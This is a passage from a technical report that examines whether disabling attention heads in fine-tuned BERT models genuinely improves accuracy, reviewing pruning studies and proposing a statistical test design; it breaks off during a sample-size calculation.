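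The paper's headline gain of 11.1 points was measured on a whole dataset of about 20,000 images, which includes the 1,000 pairs used to choose the head. The largest gain on that dataset's test set was 6.7 points. The overlap is too small to explain much of the difference, which probably has more to do with the difficulty of finding the right match among so many candidates. Still, 6.7 is the safer figure to quote.

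Lin and colleagues also found that disabling heads chosen on one Chinese dataset improved text-to-image recall on another by 2.5 points, almost as much as disabling heads chosen on the second dataset itself (2.9). In an English CLIP model, disabling heads chosen on everyday photographs raised the share of correct top results from 74.8% to 77.4% on natural images, but lowered it from 17.1% to 14.6% on pictures of program code, calculations and Chinese text. Lin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to how much these pictures differ from the photographs used to choose the heads.

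## Are the disabled heads redundant or harmful?

If disabling a head really raises BERT's score on new examples, that head must have been hurting performance. Kovaleva and colleagues instead took their gains, and the finding that many heads share the same attention patterns, as evidence that BERT is overparametrized. Redundant heads would explain why disabling one leaves the score unchanged, but not why the score rises.

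The shared patterns are also weaker evidence of redundancy than they seem. Kovaleva and colleagues trained an image classifier to sort attention maps into five types. Depending on the task, 32% to 61% of the maps fell into a mixed category that might reflect grammar or meaning, while the rest had simpler patterns, such as attending to neighbouring tokens or to [SEP]. But two heads that attend to the previous token can still pass on different information about it, because each has its own value matrix.

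### Unused, redundant and harmful heads

A head that can go without loss may be unused, meaning that nothing it supplies matters for the task. It may also be redundant, meaning that the same information reaches the output by another route. Michel and colleagues call a head redundant "given the rest of the model" if performance without it is comparable, which covers both cases. Removing several heads together can tell them apart:

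| Kind of head | Removed alone | Removed with others of its kind |
|---|---|---|
| Unused | No change | No change |
| Redundant | No change | A loss, once no other source of the information is left |
| Harmful | A gain | A larger gain, if the heads do harm independently |

Suppose a model answers "yes" when the evidence from its heads adds up to more than 1. Heads A and B both detect the same clue and contribute 2 each. Removing one of them leaves a total of 2, so the answer stays "yes", but removing both leaves 0 and the answer changes to "no". Now suppose the clue is fainter, so A and B contribute only 1 each, and a harmful head subtracts 2 for some irrelevant reason. The total is 0, and the model wrongly answers "no". Removing the harmful head raises the total to 2 and corrects the answer.

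Removing even a redundant head usually has some effect, because the evidence in this example still falls from 4 to 2, and a drop like that can change a few close predictions for better or worse. Redundancy and luck together could therefore explain the 2019 gains from disabling single heads, even if no head is harmful. In that case, only the lack of large losses is evidence for overparametrization.

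### How many heads can BERT lose at once?

Michel and colleagues removed heads from fine-tuned BERT in steps of 10%, without retraining, starting with those that had the lowest importance scores. Prasanna and colleagues later used the same score to compare fine-tuning runs. The score estimates the effect of zeroing a head from the slope of the loss when the head's switch is at 1. This estimate relies on the loss changing roughly in a straight line as the switch moves from 1 to 0.

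The slope equals the head's output multiplied by the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, which training software already computes. One forward and one backward pass per example therefore give the slopes for all 144 heads, while zeroing each head in turn takes 144 evaluations. The slope estimates the effect of removing one head while all the others remain, so it can miss the effect of removing two heads that compensate for each other.

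On MNLI, Michel and colleagues could prune about 40% of the heads (58 of 144) with no noticeable loss of accuracy. They could prune up to 60% on SST-2 and 50% on MRPC and on CoLA, the grammar task that the 2019 study left out. They don't say how many points would count as noticeable, and they didn't test RTE. They estimated the heads' importance on training data and measured the scores on development sets, so the choice of heads shouldn't have inflated the scores much.

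Removing more than 40% of the heads sharply reduced accuracy on MNLI, yet removing almost any single head had little effect. Many of the 86 or so heads that had to stay must therefore be ones that the model can lose individually but not together. One would expect this if the heads were redundant rather than unused, since unused heads could all be removed at once.

The translation model gives a clearer example, because Michel and colleagues published the effect of every head in its encoder. In the encoder's second layer, zeroing any one of the 16 heads raised the BLEU score or left it unchanged, and two of the gains were statistically significant. If these effects added up, removing 15 of the heads would raise the score by 0.9 to 1.1 BLEU, depending on which one stayed (calculated here from the published table). When Michel and colleagues removed 15 heads and kept the best one, the score fell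 by 0.16 BLEU.

Heads that each look harmful when tested individually can still be useful together, possibly because their combined output is too large. Suppose the ideal signal from a layer is 10 and its 12 heads supply 1 each. The squared error is $(12 - 10)^2 = 4$. Removing any one head cuts it to 1, but removing 11 raises it to 81. Every one of these heads is harmful by the definition used here, because the model does better without it, but none of them carries misleading information. Shrinking all 12 outputs by a twelfth would reduce the error by the same amount as removing one head.

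Overshooting could also explain why disabling a random head helped on average on MRPC and RTE. This is speculative, because uniform attention changes a head's output without necessarily shrinking it, and a baseline that scored low by chance would explain the same result.

### Can other heads take over?

Prasanna and colleagues then tested whether the parts that pruning removed could also have performed the tasks. For each task, they compared three subnetworks of equal size. The "good" one consisted of the heads and feed-forward networks that survived pruning, and another was selected at random. The "bad" one consisted of the parts that pruning had removed, plus randomly chosen survivors to make up the size, because the good subnetworks usually contained more than half of the model. They scored each subnetwork as it was, then reset it to the pre-trained weights, fine-tuned it on the task and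 scored it again.

The table shows accuracy on the development sets, in per cent, averaged over five seeds:

| Task | Always the most common answer | Full model | Good / random / bad, no retraining | Good / random / bad, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 35 | 84 | 76 / 64 / 60 | 80 / 79 / 80 |
| QNLI | 51 | 92 | 83 / 69 / 63 | 89 / 84 / 77 |
| SST-2 | 51 | 93 | 84 / 69 / 62 | 87 / 89 / 86 |
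| MRPC | 68 | 84 | 77 / 48 / 43 | 77 / 68 / 68 |
| RTE | 53 | 63 | 57 / 51 / 49 | 58 / 56 / 59 |

The good subnetworks score 6 to 9 points below the full model because Prasanna and colleagues kept pruning as long as the model retained 90% of its original score. That threshold is lenient on RTE, where the full model scores only 10 points above always giving the most common answer and the good subnetwork loses 6 of those points. These results are therefore not evidence that the removed heads made no difference.

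After retraining, the random subnetworks mostly came close to the good ones, and even the bad ones learned most tasks fairly well. The exception was MRPC, where the random and bad subnetworks averaged no better than always guessing the most common answer, although the random ones' scores had a standard deviation of 21 points between runs.

Without retraining, the random subnetwork scored 12 points below the good one on MNLI and 29 points below it on MRPC, so the heads in a finished checkpoint are not interchangeable. The retraining results show that pre-trained BERT contains several subnetworks that can each learn the same task. The results without retraining are more relevant here because the 2019 study disabled heads in finished checkpoints.

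The contrast is starker in much smaller subnetworks. Prasanna and colleagues kept only the heads and feed-forward networks that had survived in all five runs, about 10 to 30% of the model. On MNLI, this subnetwork scored 34% before retraining, no better than guessing among three answers, and 76% after retraining. An equally small subnetwork made of the parts least likely to survive scored 77% after retraining.

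They also found that a head's importance depends on the feed-forward networks as well as the other heads. At the 90% threshold, about 22% of the heads remained when they pruned only heads, and about 49% remained when they also pruned feed-forward networks. They attribute this to the model having to rely more on its heads when it has fewer feed-forward networks. A head may therefore be redundant partly because a feed-forward network provides some of the same information, so a head that looks dispensable in the full model may be needed in a smaller one.

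### The first layer on RTE

The 3.2-point gain on RTE came from disabling a whole layer. In *On the Effect of Dropping Layers of Pre-trained Transformer Models*, Sajjad, Dalvi and colleagues (2020) removed entire layers from BERT-base before fine-tuning it on GLUE. Dropping the top six of the 12 layers lowered the average score by only 2.9 points. Of the strategies they tried, dropping layers from the bottom lowered performance the most.

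This result seems to count against the claim that BERT does better on RTE without its first layer's attention, but it does not directly contradict it. Sajjad and colleagues removed the feed-forward networks as well as the attention, and always removed at least two bottom layers at a time. Uniform attention keeps these networks, so their loss could explain the low scores. The scores are also averages over several tasks, so they don't isolate the effect on RTE.

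Their RTE results are more useful as a warning about noise:

| Top layers dropped from BERT | RTE accuracy | Correct answers out of 277 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.87 | 188 |
| 2 | 62.82 | 174 |
| 4 | 67.87 | 188 |
| 6 | 64.98 | 180 |

Dropping two layers reduces the number of correct answers by 14, and dropping two more reverses the loss, which is hard to explain except by chance. Sajjad and colleagues attribute it to the small development set, and even the 5.05-point drop was not significant under McNemar's test. They also found that RoBERTa scored 2.89 points higher on RTE (eight examples) and 1.23 points higher on MRPC (five examples) without its top two layers, gains similar to those of 2019. However, each of their scores comes from a separate fine-tuning run, so the 2019 gain, which was measured within one checkpoint, could be more reliable.

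*How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* is closer to the 2019 method. The researchers averaged each head's attention matrices over a task's training texts and used that average for every input. They kept the pre-trained weights frozen and trained a classifier on top. Replacing the attention in every head lowered scores by a relative 8% on average across six models and six tasks. Replacing it in only half the heads lowered scores slightly, and sometimes raised them for BERT-base. The researchers chose that half by training a mixture of each head's own attention and its constant average, then replacing the heads whose mixtures gave the average the most weight.

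Zeroing every head did more damage than making attention constant. On SST-2, RoBERTa-base scored 91% with normal attention, 87% with constant attention and 80% with all heads zeroed. On a task that requires finding names in text, the F1 scores were 92, 89 and 57. Heads therefore seem to contribute much of their value by moving information between tokens, and less by adapting the attention weights to each text. The F1 scores on MRPC (85, 82 and 80) are less informative because a model that always answers "yes" gets about 81.

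In *Data-Informed Global Sparseness in Attention Mechanisms for Deep Neural Networks*, Rugina, Dangovski and colleagues (2020) removed single connections with low average attention between token positions, rather than whole heads, and then retrained. They report that they could remove about half of the attention computation on GLUE while maintaining the quality of the results.

Given these studies, it is unsurprising that a model could lose the learned attention of one layer without getting worse. This is especially plausible for the first layer, since some heads in the lower layers already spread their attention broadly. Michel and colleagues got a similar result when they zeroed 11 of the 12 heads in the first layer of their MNLI model. It lost 0.01 points, or about one example.

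None of this accounts for a gain of 3.2 points. Neither study of attention weights fine-tuned BERT and then disabled heads without further training, and the constant-attention study didn't include RTE. MNLI and RTE test nearly the same thing, whether one text follows from another. If the first layer's attention interfered with this task, one would expect a gain on MNLI as well, where a far larger development set makes real effects easier to see. Kovaleva and colleagues report a loss of up to 0.2 points there, probably for the same layer. The comparison isn't decisive, because MNLI has about 158 times as many training examples as RTE, so fine-tuning may have had enough data to correct the problem.

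### Heads that interfere between languages

Direct evidence of harmful heads comes from multilingual models. A model of fixed size gets worse at all its languages as more are added, which researchers call interference. The usual remedy is to make the model bigger. Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, removed heads instead, and performance in a target language improved by up to 24.7% across sentence classification and structural prediction, with gains on both.

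They found these heads with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among a team. A head's Shapley value is the average change in the score when it is switched on, taken over every order in which the heads could be switched on one at a time. If a model scores 60 without heads A and B, and 70 with either or both, removing just one of them changes nothing, so testing heads individually would credit neither. In the Shapley calculation, whichever is switched on first adds 10 and the other adds 0, so each gets an average of 5. An unused head gets 0, and a head that lowers the score in most combinations gets a negative value.

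This makes Shapley values better suited to the question than single-head removal, which doesn't distinguish redundant heads from unused ones, or the importance score, which doesn't distinguish helpful heads from harmful ones. However, computing them exactly for BERT-base would require evaluating all $2^{144}$ combinations of heads, so in practice one has to estimate them from a sample.

### How training can produce a harmful head

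A good training procedure might be expected to get rid of harmful heads. Nguyen and colleagues, whose held-out gains in general-purpose models are the best evidence that removing heads can help, also proved a theorem about how such heads can arise. Their simplified model has three heads and learns two tasks. The inputs $U$, $V$ and $W$ are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are positive constants:

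- Task A shows the model $U$ and $V$, and the right answer is $bV$.
- Task B shows it $U$ and $W$, and the right answer is $aU + cW$.

The model multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the results. It has to use the same coefficient for $U$ in both tasks, although the right value is 0 for task A and $a$ for task B. Training on both tasks equally leads to a compromise of $a/2$, while the coefficients for $V$ and $W$ can be exactly right.

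Take $a = 2$ and $b = c = 1$. The coefficient for $U$ is then 1, which is 1 too high for task A and 1 too low for task B, so each task has a mean squared error of 1. Now remove a head that carries only the $U$ coefficient:

| Model | Coefficient for $U$ | Error on task A | Error on task B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on both tasks | 1 | $(1 - 0)^2 = 1$ | $(1 - 2)^2 = 1$ | 2 |
| Without the head that carries $U$ | 0 | $(0 - 0)^2 = 0$ | $(0 - 2)^2 = 4$ | 4 |

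The error on task A is now zero, but the error on task B is four times as large. Training had not failed, since the original model has the lowest possible total error. The head is harmful only if we judge the model on task A alone.

This works only if one head carries the $U$ coefficient and nothing else that matters. The total error doesn't require that, because the three heads could share each coefficient in any proportion. The difficult part of the proof shows that gradient descent from small random starting weights concentrates each coefficient almost entirely in one head, and that each of the three heads is equally likely to get it. The head with $U$ therefore carries neither $V$ nor $W$ with probability

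$$\frac{2}{3} \times \frac{2}{3} = \frac{4}{9}$$

The odds are better for task A alone. If $U$ and $W$ share a head, removing that head still cuts task A's error to 0, because task A doesn't use $W$, but it raises task B's error to 5. By this calculation, which goes slightly beyond the theorem as stated, task A benefits whenever $U$ and $V$ are in different heads, which happens with probability 2/3.

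Nguyen and colleagues present this as one possible mechanism and say it doesn't establish the cause of the gains in their language models. The simplified model has noiseless data, and its heads can't combine different inputs. They used GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to help construct and prove the theorems, and say they verified the results.

### Does this apply to BERT fine-tuned on one task?

It doesn't apply directly. If the same simplified model is trained on task A alone, the coefficient for $U$ and the error both go to 0, so removing a head couldn't help. The 2019 runs fine-tuned on RTE and MRPC separately, so no compromise between the two tasks was necessary.

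Still, a model trained for one task can apparently have harmful heads. Removing any one of four encoder heads from the translation model, which was trained only to translate, significantly raised its BLEU score. This may be partly because training and testing use different measures. Such models usually learn to predict the next word of a reference translation, while BLEU measures how much whole translations overlap with the references, so the best weights for one need not be the best for the other. The mismatch is milder for BERT, where fine-tuning minimizes a loss and GLUE mostly counts correct answers.

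Pre-training could also take the place of task B. Suppose predicting masked words left the coefficient for $U$ at 2, and the best value for RTE is 0. Fine-tuning would move the coefficient towards 0 but might stop too early, because BERT gets only about 234 updates on RTE, compared with about 36,800 on MNLI. Kovaleva and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed attention most in the last two layers on every task except QQP. The first layer's attention was therefore probably still close to its pre-trained state.

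If such leftovers explain the gains, the tasks with the least training data should benefit most from disabling heads. RTE and MRPC fit this, but they also have the smallest development sets, so chance would produce larger gains on them too. STS-B fits less well, because it has the third-smallest training set of the seven tasks but the smallest gain. Disabling a single head raised its score by at most 0.1 points, although its different metric makes the comparison uncertain. SST-2 would be a better test, because it has plenty of training data and a small development set. Leftover interference should produce little gain there, while chance should produce more. Kovaleva and colleagues don't state the size of their SST-2 gain.

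## Could disabling a head help by reducing overfitting?

Fine-tuning on RTE may have stopped too early to turn down a harmful head, but it may also have gone too far. A model overfits when its weights fit the training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. BERT-base has vastly more weights than RTE has training examples, so fine-tuning could easily teach it quirks of those examples, and disabling a head might cancel some of them. (Choosing a head that happens to suit the development set is a different problem, the selection effect.)

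If overfitting explains the 2019 gains, they should be largest on tasks with little training data. MRPC and RTE fit this, but with such small development sets, chance predicts the same pattern. Disabling the right head should also lower accuracy on the training examples while raising it on new ones. This second prediction is more useful because other explanations don't share it:

| Why the score rose | Accuracy on training examples | Accuracy on new examples |
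|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Falls | Rises |
| Fine-tuning stopped too early | Probably rises | Rises |
| Chance | Changes little or falls | No gain on average |

A fall in training accuracy alone wouldn't show that disabling a head reduced overfitting. Fine-tuning adjusted all the weights to work together on the training examples, so almost any damage to the model could lower its accuracy on them.

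No published study appears to have measured training accuracy with single heads disabled in a fine-tuned BERT. Kovaleva and colleagues report only development scores, even for the intact models, so readers can't tell how closely those models fitted their training data. Measuring this would take little compute, since it requires no retraining.

### Too much training or too little?

Research on why fine-tuning goes wrong on small tasks mostly points away from overfitting. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* examined failed runs of BERT-large on RTE. Their training loss stayed at about the level of guessing, so the models hadn't learned even the training examples. The paper traced this to vanishing gradients. The gradients, which determine how the weights change, became tiny in the lower layers, so those layers learned very little.

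They also trained BERT-large on RTE for 20 passes over the data instead of three. Development accuracy didn't fall, even when the training loss was as low as 0.00001. With their recommended settings, 25 runs averaged 67.3%, compared with 50.9% for the original three-pass recipe.

These models had almost no training loss, so they got practically every training example right, yet they got about a third of the development examples wrong. That is severe overfitting in one sense, but it can explain the 2019 gains only if fitting the training examples less closely would make the model do better on new ones. Stopping training earlier is the simplest way to get a looser fit, and it didn't help on RTE. This result makes overfitting a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because disabling a head could still remove one bad part of the fit, which stopping early can't do.

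Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, traced much of the trouble to the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. BERT's optimizer is a version of Adam, which divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first. Standard Adam corrects for this, but Devlin and colleagues left the correction out. With the usual settings, this makes the update at step $t$ too large by a factor of

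$$\frac{1 - 0.9^t}{\sqrt{1 - 0.999^t}}$$

The factor is 3.2 at the first step, peaks at about 6.6 around step 12, and is still 2.2 at step 234, the end of three passes over RTE. On MNLI, which takes far more steps, it is close to 1 for most of training.

Without the correction, 48% of the RTE runs by Zhang and colleagues scored below 55%, which is close to guessing. The training loss was also worse on average, and they concluded that these models were underfitting.

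They then tried two other changes, with the correction in place. One was to train for longer. The other was to replace the pre-trained weights in up to six of BERT-large's top layers with random values before fine-tuning, because those layers may be too specialized for pre-training. The table shows accuracy on RTE, in per cent, averaged over 20 seeds:

| Weights at the start of fine-tuning | Three passes | Longer training |
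|---|---|---|
| All layers pre-trained | 69.5 | 72.3 |
| Top layers random | 72.6 | 73.1 |

These gains are about as large as the 2019 gain from disabling the first layer, and they are uncertain for a similar reason. Zhang and colleagues used half of the development set to choose settings, so the final scores are based on 139 examples, and a gain of three points is a difference of about four examples.

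Their MNLI result is more convincing. They fine-tuned on only 1,000 MNLI examples and tested on about 9,800 others. Accuracy was 52.2% after three passes and 67.5% after longer training. If three passes were already too many, one would expect longer training to lower accuracy, not raise it by 15 points. Weight decay, a standard remedy for overfitting that keeps the weights small, made no noticeable difference on the small tasks they tested. On the full MRPC training set, however, longer training didn't help (an F1 of 90.5 against 90.8), so undertraining isn't a problem on every small task.

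The 2019 models probably lacked the correction too. Kovaleva and colleagues used an early Hugging Face version of BERT, and according to Zhang and colleagues, the Hugging Face library didn't change its default optimizer until July 2019. But Kovaleva and colleagues used BERT-base, in which *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* found no such instability, and their RTE model clearly hadn't failed. It may still have been somewhat undertrained, which would fit the idea that disabling attention removed leftovers from pre-training. The random top layers support that idea only weakly, since the 2019 gain on RTE came from the first layer rather than the top ones.

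### Removing heads and retraining

Two studies present the removal of heads as a way to make BERT generalize better, but both retrained the model afterwards.

*AUBER* (Lee, Lee and Kang, 2020) used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to choose which heads to remove from BERT-base, working one layer at a time and fine-tuning the remaining weights after each layer. On RTE, it removed 87 of the 144 heads, and correct answers on the development set rose from 176 to 184. On MRPC, it removed 20 heads, and correct answers rose from 343 to 351. Removing the same number of heads at random brought no gain, so the extra fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the improvement.

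Lee and colleagues describe their method as a cure for overfitting, but it rewards removing a head if accuracy rises on a random part of the training set, which the model has already learned from. If overfitting were the problem, removing the right heads should lower accuracy on those examples. A rise would mean that the heads were harmful even on the training data, as one would expect after too little fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues don't publish these accuracies, which would be the closest thing to the missing measurement. They also mention failed runs on small datasets as part of the problem, but those failures seem to come from underfitting.

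In *Super Tickets in Pre-Trained Language Models*, Liang, Zuo and colleagues (2021) give stronger evidence that smaller models generalize better. They fine-tuned BERT-base, removed the heads and feed-forward networks with the lowest importance scores, reset the remaining weights to their pre-trained values and fine-tuned again. Averaged over five seeds, development accuracy rose from 69.2% to 72.5% on RTE and from 86.2% to 87.5% on MRPC, but stayed at 84.5% on MNLI. They chose how much to remove by comparing eight levels of pruning on a tenth of the development examples, which may have slightly inflated the gains.

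They also submitted their predictions to GLUE's test server, where the pruned model got 69.6% on RTE. They compare this with the 66.4% that Devlin and colleagues published for the full model in 2018, so some of the difference could come from better training settings.

Liang and colleagues attribute the gains to lower variance, meaning that the trained model depends less on its particular training examples and random seed. In their view, parts of BERT that contribute little to a task mainly add variance, so removing them helps most when training data is scarce. In BERT-large, the standard deviation between seeds on RTE did fall, from 1.17 to 0.72 points. Pruning also helped more when they fine-tuned on only part of one task's training data.

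That last experiment avoids the problem with MRPC and RTE, because the training set shrinks while the development set presumably stays the same. A similar experiment for disabled heads could fine-tune BERT on 2,500 MNLI examples, disable each head in turn and score the results on all 9,815 development examples. If the gains were much larger than for a model fine-tuned on the full training set, the size of the development set couldn't be the reason. Undertraining still could be, so the experiment should also record training accuracy.

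Still, Liang and colleagues' result doesn't apply to a fine-tuned checkpoint that isn't retrained. After pruning, they reset the remaining weights and retrained them on the task without the missing heads. Disabling a head without retraining leaves all the other weights unchanged, so they stay as overfitted as before.

### Dropping heads during training

Zhou, Ge and colleagues (2020), in *Scheduled DropHead*, did the reverse of the 2019 experiment by switching heads off during training and using all of them afterwards. At each training step, their method drops heads at random and scales up the output of the others to compensate. The share of dropped heads starts high, falls to zero early in training and then rises again.

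They tested it on BERT-base with seven text classification datasets, which did not include RTE or MRPC. Accuracy rose on all seven, by 0.1 to 0.9 points (medians of five runs), although most of the gains were significant only at the lenient threshold of p < 0.1. The two largest gains were on the two smallest datasets, which fits the idea that the method reduces overfitting.

Dropping heads during training can reduce overfitting, but this doesn't imply that disabling them afterwards will. Suppose the right output for some input is 1, and two heads supply 5 and −4. The sum is right only because two large errors cancel out. If they cancel on the training examples but not on new ones, the model overfits. Dropping heads during training discourages this arrangement, because each head has to be useful when the other is missing. If each training step drops one of the two heads at random and doubles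 the other's output, the best solution is for each head to supply 0.5. But if the model was trained without dropping heads, disabling the second head afterwards changes the output from 1 to 5, which makes the model much worse even though it was overfitting.

Zhou, Ge and colleagues also masked single heads after training, in English–German translation models, to find the head in each layer whose removal did the most damage. In the attention that links the two languages, removing that head lowered BLEU by an average of 1.05 after normal training and 0.70 after training with DropHead, so DropHead had made the model less dependent on any one head. Because they report only the most damaging removals, their results don't establish whether removing some other head would have helped.

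### A badly placed threshold

Disabling a head could raise the score without making the model any better at telling the two answers apart. On a yes-or-no task, let $z(x)$ be the model's score for "yes" on example $x$ minus its score for "no", so that it answers "yes" when $z(x)$ is above zero. Disabling a head changes this to

$$z'(x) = z(x) + \bar{d} + r(x)$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the average change over all examples and $r(x)$ is whatever is specific to this one. The average change has the same effect as moving the threshold from 0 to $-\bar{d}$. If the old threshold was badly placed, the score can rise even if $r(x)$ is useless noise.

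The MRPC model may have predicted "yes" too often, given its roughly 54 false positives and only 18 false negatives. If disabling a head changed the 15 least certain "yes" answers to "no", and ten of those had been wrong, the model would make a net gain of five correct answers, or 1.2 percentage points of accuracy.

This could also explain why disabling a random head helped on average on MRPC, though that is conjecture. If most heads contribute evidence that two sentences match, disabling almost any of them would weaken that evidence and produce fewer "yes" answers, which would help a model that predicts "yes" too often. The QQP model seems to have had the opposite bias. Its published scores imply that it labeled about a quarter of the question pairs as duplicates, when about 37% were. If the conjecture is right, disabling a random head should therefore lower accuracy on QQP on average, but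 Kovaleva and colleagues don't state that average.

Lee and colleagues' largest gain may be an extreme case. On WNLI, the tiny pronoun task, their method raised the number of correct answers from 33 to 40 out of 71. But models pruned in five different ways, with 86 to 101 heads removed, all got exactly 40 right. That would be an odd coincidence unless all five models gave the same answer to every question. The paper doesn't show individual answers, so this too is a guess.

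The threshold explanation is fairly easy to test. A researcher would set aside labelled examples that weren't used for fine-tuning or for choosing the head, and use them to find the best threshold for the intact model and for the masked one. The two models would then be compared on further examples. If the gain disappears, a better threshold would have improved the intact model as much as disabling the head did. Training examples aren't suitable for setting the threshold, because fine-tuning has already fitted the model's scores to their labels.

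### A head that carries a shortcut

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the right answer in a dataset but isn't what the task is meant to test. On RTE, for instance, a model might predict that the second text follows from the first whenever they share most of their words. This fails on the pair about weapons in Iraq, whose words are almost the same but whose first text reports that nobody had found any. Disabling a head that detects shared words might force the model to use better evidence.

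Kovaleva and colleagues' own results count against this. The two word-matching heads in their RTE and STS-B models are the most obvious candidates for encoding a shortcut, but they were among the heads that lowered performance when disabled.

RTE's development examples come from the same sources as its training examples, so a shortcut that works on the training set should usually work on the development set too. Disabling the head that implements the shortcut should then lower the development score. A shortcut could explain the 2019 gains only if it worked much less well on the development set, and there is no evidence of that.

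Disabling such a head might still help on other kinds of text. One could test this with HANS, a set of sentence pairs that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen published in 2019 to expose such shortcuts. In many of the pairs, the two sentences share nearly all their words but the second doesn't follow from the first, as with "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge" (an invented example). If the two word-matching heads implement such a shortcut, disabling them should lower accuracy on RTE's development set and raise it on these pairs.

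A shift in the model's decision threshold could produce the same result, because any mask that makes the model predict "no" more often will raise accuracy on pairs where "no" is right. HANS also contains pairs where the second sentence does follow from the first, and accuracy on those would fall. To check for this, a researcher would have to reset the threshold for each model and then report accuracy on the two kinds of pairs separately.

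## How should a claimed gain be tested?

When disabling a head raises a score, the head may be harmful in every fine-tuning run or in only one checkpoint, or the gain may be due to chance. One experiment on MRPC or RTE could tell these cases apart. The design proposed below, including its sample-size calculations, is original to this report.

### Three parts of a gain

Suppose a researcher disables head $h$ in run $s$ and measures the change in accuracy. That gain has three parts:

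$$G_{hs} = \mu_h + \delta_{hs} + \varepsilon_{hs}$$

Here $\mu_h$ is the average effect of disabling the head over all possible fine-tuning runs, $\delta_{hs}$ is how far this run departs from that average, and $\varepsilon_{hs}$ is the sampling error from using a limited number of examples.

A gain of 3 points might consist of 0.5 points from the head's average effect across runs, 1 point specific to the fine-tuning run ($\delta$) and 1.5 points specific to the evaluation examples ($\varepsilon$). The same checkpoint would then gain 1.5 points on average on new examples, and a new run would gain only 0.5. Picking the best of 144 heads favours heads for which all three parts happen to be high. New examples correct the bias in $\varepsilon$ and new runs correct the bias in $\delta$, so a full test needs both.

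Card and colleagues similarly distinguish three kinds of claim about two trained models. The first compares them on a particular test set, the second on the kind of data the test set came from, and the third compares the procedures used to train them, so differences between runs also matter. Calling a head harmful for RTE is a claim of the third kind, but the 2019 scores directly support only a claim of the first kind.

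Gains would differ between runs even if sampling error were the only cause. To separate this error from $\delta$, one can split the held-out examples into two halves and measure each run's gain on both. A run's two gains share $\mu$ and $\delta$ but have separate sampling errors. If runs with a large gain on one half also tend to have a large gain on the other, the runs really differ. The covariance between the two gains across runs estimates the variance of $\delta$.

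### Where can held-out examples come from?

GLUE's test labels are private, so researchers often use the development set for both selection and testing. Prasanna and colleagues did this when they looked for the important heads, and said they therefore didn't expect the resulting subnetworks to generalize to other data.

The training set can supply more labels for the search, but only if the researcher sets those examples aside before fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model may get nearly all of its training examples right, which leaves almost no errors for a mask to fix. The search would then tend to select heads whose removal breaks the fewest memorized answers, and it could miss a head whose removal helps on new examples.

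RTE has 2,767 labelled examples in its training and development sets combined, and MRPC has 4,076. Splitting either total into ten equal parts makes each part almost exactly as large as the official development set (277 examples for RTE, 408 for MRPC). A run can train on eight parts (89% of the usual number of training examples), use the ninth for selection and hold out the tenth. If the parts then rotate, every labelled example is held out once.

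GLUE's website could provide a second test if it still scores submissions. It reports only overall scores, but these are enough for a paired test on a yes-or-no task. Wherever the intact and masked models' predictions differ, the mask has either fixed an answer or broken one, and these differences can be counted without labels. If a mask changes 120 of the 3,000 RTE test predictions and accuracy rises by one point, or 30 examples, it must have fixed 75 answers and broken 45, which gives p ≈ 0.006. Rounding in the published scores could shift these counts slightly. The researcher should submit only one masked model to avoid a new selection effect.

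MRPC and RTE are older than GLUE, so their original releases may include labels for some of the test examples. Anyone using those labels would have to check whether the examples overlap with the training data.

### The experiment, step by step

1. **Fix the plan.** Write down the rule for choosing heads, the number of runs and the smallest gain worth detecting. Card and colleagues recommend calculating statistical power before an evaluation, and warn that anyone who keeps adding data until a result is significant will eventually get one.
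2. **Divide the labelled examples into ten parts.** Pairs that share a sentence should go in the same part, so that the model can't meet half of a held-out example in training.
3. **Fine-tune BERT-base ten times on each of the ten splits.** Every run gets its own seed, for 100 runs in all.
4. **Check the intact models.** In the five-seed studies described earlier, BERT-base averaged 63% and 69% on RTE, and 84% and 86% on MRPC. Scores well below these suggest a problem with the training, which the researcher should fix before disabling anything.
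5. **Disable each of the 144 heads in turn on the selection part.** Choose one head for each run, as the 2019 study apparently did for its single checkpoint. Then divide the ten runs of each split into two groups of five, and choose the head with the best average gain in each group.
6. **Measure the chosen heads once on the held-out part.** Test the head chosen for a single run in that same run. Test the head chosen for a group in the other group of five.
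7. **Combine the ten splits.** Count how often different splits lead to the same head, and average the held-out gains.

In step 5, choosing a head for one run tests whether someone with a finished checkpoint can improve it by disabling that head. A head chosen over five runs is more likely to be consistently harmful, because the quirks of single runs partly cancel out.

Comparing heads within a single run is an unreliable way to find one whose removal helps. If disabling a head changes 4% of the answers, the sampling error in its measured gain has a standard deviation of about one point on 408 MRPC examples. Among 143 heads whose removal has no real effect on accuracy, the largest measured gain would then be about 2.6 points if their errors were independent. A head whose removal is really worth one point would show the largest gain less than one time in ten. Averaging over five runs improves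 those odds, but how much depends on whether disabling the head changes the same answers in every run.

Step 6 uses different runs to choose the group and to test it, which avoids a selection effect. The best average over five runs is partly due to luck in those runs, and testing the same runs on new examples wouldn't reveal that.

For each run, the search takes only about twice as much computation as the fine-tuning itself, assuming that training on an example takes three times as much as scoring it. It would be practical, then, to repeat the whole experiment with longer training and the corrected optimizer. If the gains disappear, undertraining was probably the cause. Comparing accuracy on the training examples with and without the chosen head would help test the overfitting explanation.

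### How many examples does it take?

The manual page for Stata's *power pairedproportions*, a command in a statistics program, gives a formula that Connor published in 1987 for planning a McNemar test. Let $p_{\text{disc}}$ be the share of discordant examples and $p_{\text{diff}}$ the true gain, both as proportions. For a two-sided test, the number of examples is approximately

$$n = \left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha/2}\sqrt{p_{\text{disc}}} + z_{1-\beta}\sqrt{p_{\text{disc}} - p_{\text{diff}}^2}}{p_{\text{diff}}}\right)^2$$

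The two $z$ values come from the normal distribution. The first is 1.96 for the usual threshold of 0.05, and the second is 0.84 for 80% power.

Take a gain of one point with 4% of examples discordant, so that the mask fixes 2.5% of the answers and breaks 1.5%:

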